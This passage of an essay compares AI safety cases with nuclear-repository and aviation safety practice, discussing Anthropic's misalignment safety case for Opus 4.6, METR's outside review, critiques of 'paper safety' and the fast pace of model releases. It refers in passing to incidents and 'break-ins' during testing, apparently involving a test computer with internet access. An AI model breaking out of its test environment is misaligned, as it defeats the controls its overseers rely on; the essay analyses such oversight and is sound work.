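Assessors with this kind of access can look for evidence that nobody inside the company has examined, which Anthropic's own process failed to do. They can't remove the basic uncertainty about future behavior, and they may come to share the assumptions of the people they work with. The company still decides whether to release the model, so in that respect the assessors are more like the Board than like NRC, which could refuse a license.

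### Evidence from the whole life of a model

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases are too often used to justify a release after the fact. The developer finishes the model, looks for problems and calls the model safe if it finds none. In aviation, they point out, engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design, and not just because the test planes did not crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a way to approve a decision someone has already made.

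They propose that developers begin by identifying hazards, then record how they reduced each one during training, release and later use. To reduce the risk that a model gives weapons advice, for example, a developer could examine the training data, train the model to refuse and add guardrails. Someone would then have to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

The incidents support much of this. A hazard analysis of the testing program might have covered what would happen if a test computer had an internet connection, long before anyone rated the finished models. The objection is less fair to the report on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic discussed training incentives and safeguards as well as tests of the finished model. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers know a good deal about how a change in a wing will affect flight, whereas AI developers often learn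 what a change in training did by testing the result. A complete record of their decisions would reveal careless ones, but it would not be enough to predict how the model behaves.

Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases mainly as a way to expose weak reasoning. The developer has to write out the argument, and everyone assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

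The report on Opus 4.6 gives their defense some support. METR could identify weak supporting claims because Anthropic had stated them separately. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker recalls that his team ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. Small claims are easier to test and abandon. If a company had published only "our model is safe," outsiders would have had much less to check against the later incidents.

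### Months instead of millennia

AI developers have a large advantage over repository modelers because their forecasts cover only months. Anthropic revised its overall rating about six months after the report on Opus 4.6. Developers who keep comparing their forecasts with events could build a track record, as weather forecasters have. They can also run an AI model millions of times, whereas DOE has a single site to observe at Yucca Mountain.

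AI has no counterpart to mass balance or Darcy's law. Hydrologists disagreed about where the water went at Yucca Mountain, but they could all assume it was conserved. AI developers mostly have trends. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored about 159 and 161 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, with each score uncertain by several points. Both were well above the line that fitted earlier models. Anthropic interpreted this as a single upward jump, after which the old trend resumed. This may be correct, but nobody can tell from a fitted line why the jump happened or whether there will be another.

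The models also change faster than people can study them. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because it resembled Opus 4.5, but warned that this argument would not cover all future models. Mythos Preview arrived in April, and Mowshowitz describes it as several releases' worth of progress at once. Mythos 5 followed nine weeks later. METR's investigation of the break-ins has an initial term of eight weeks, so by the time METR reports on one model, the company may be using the next.
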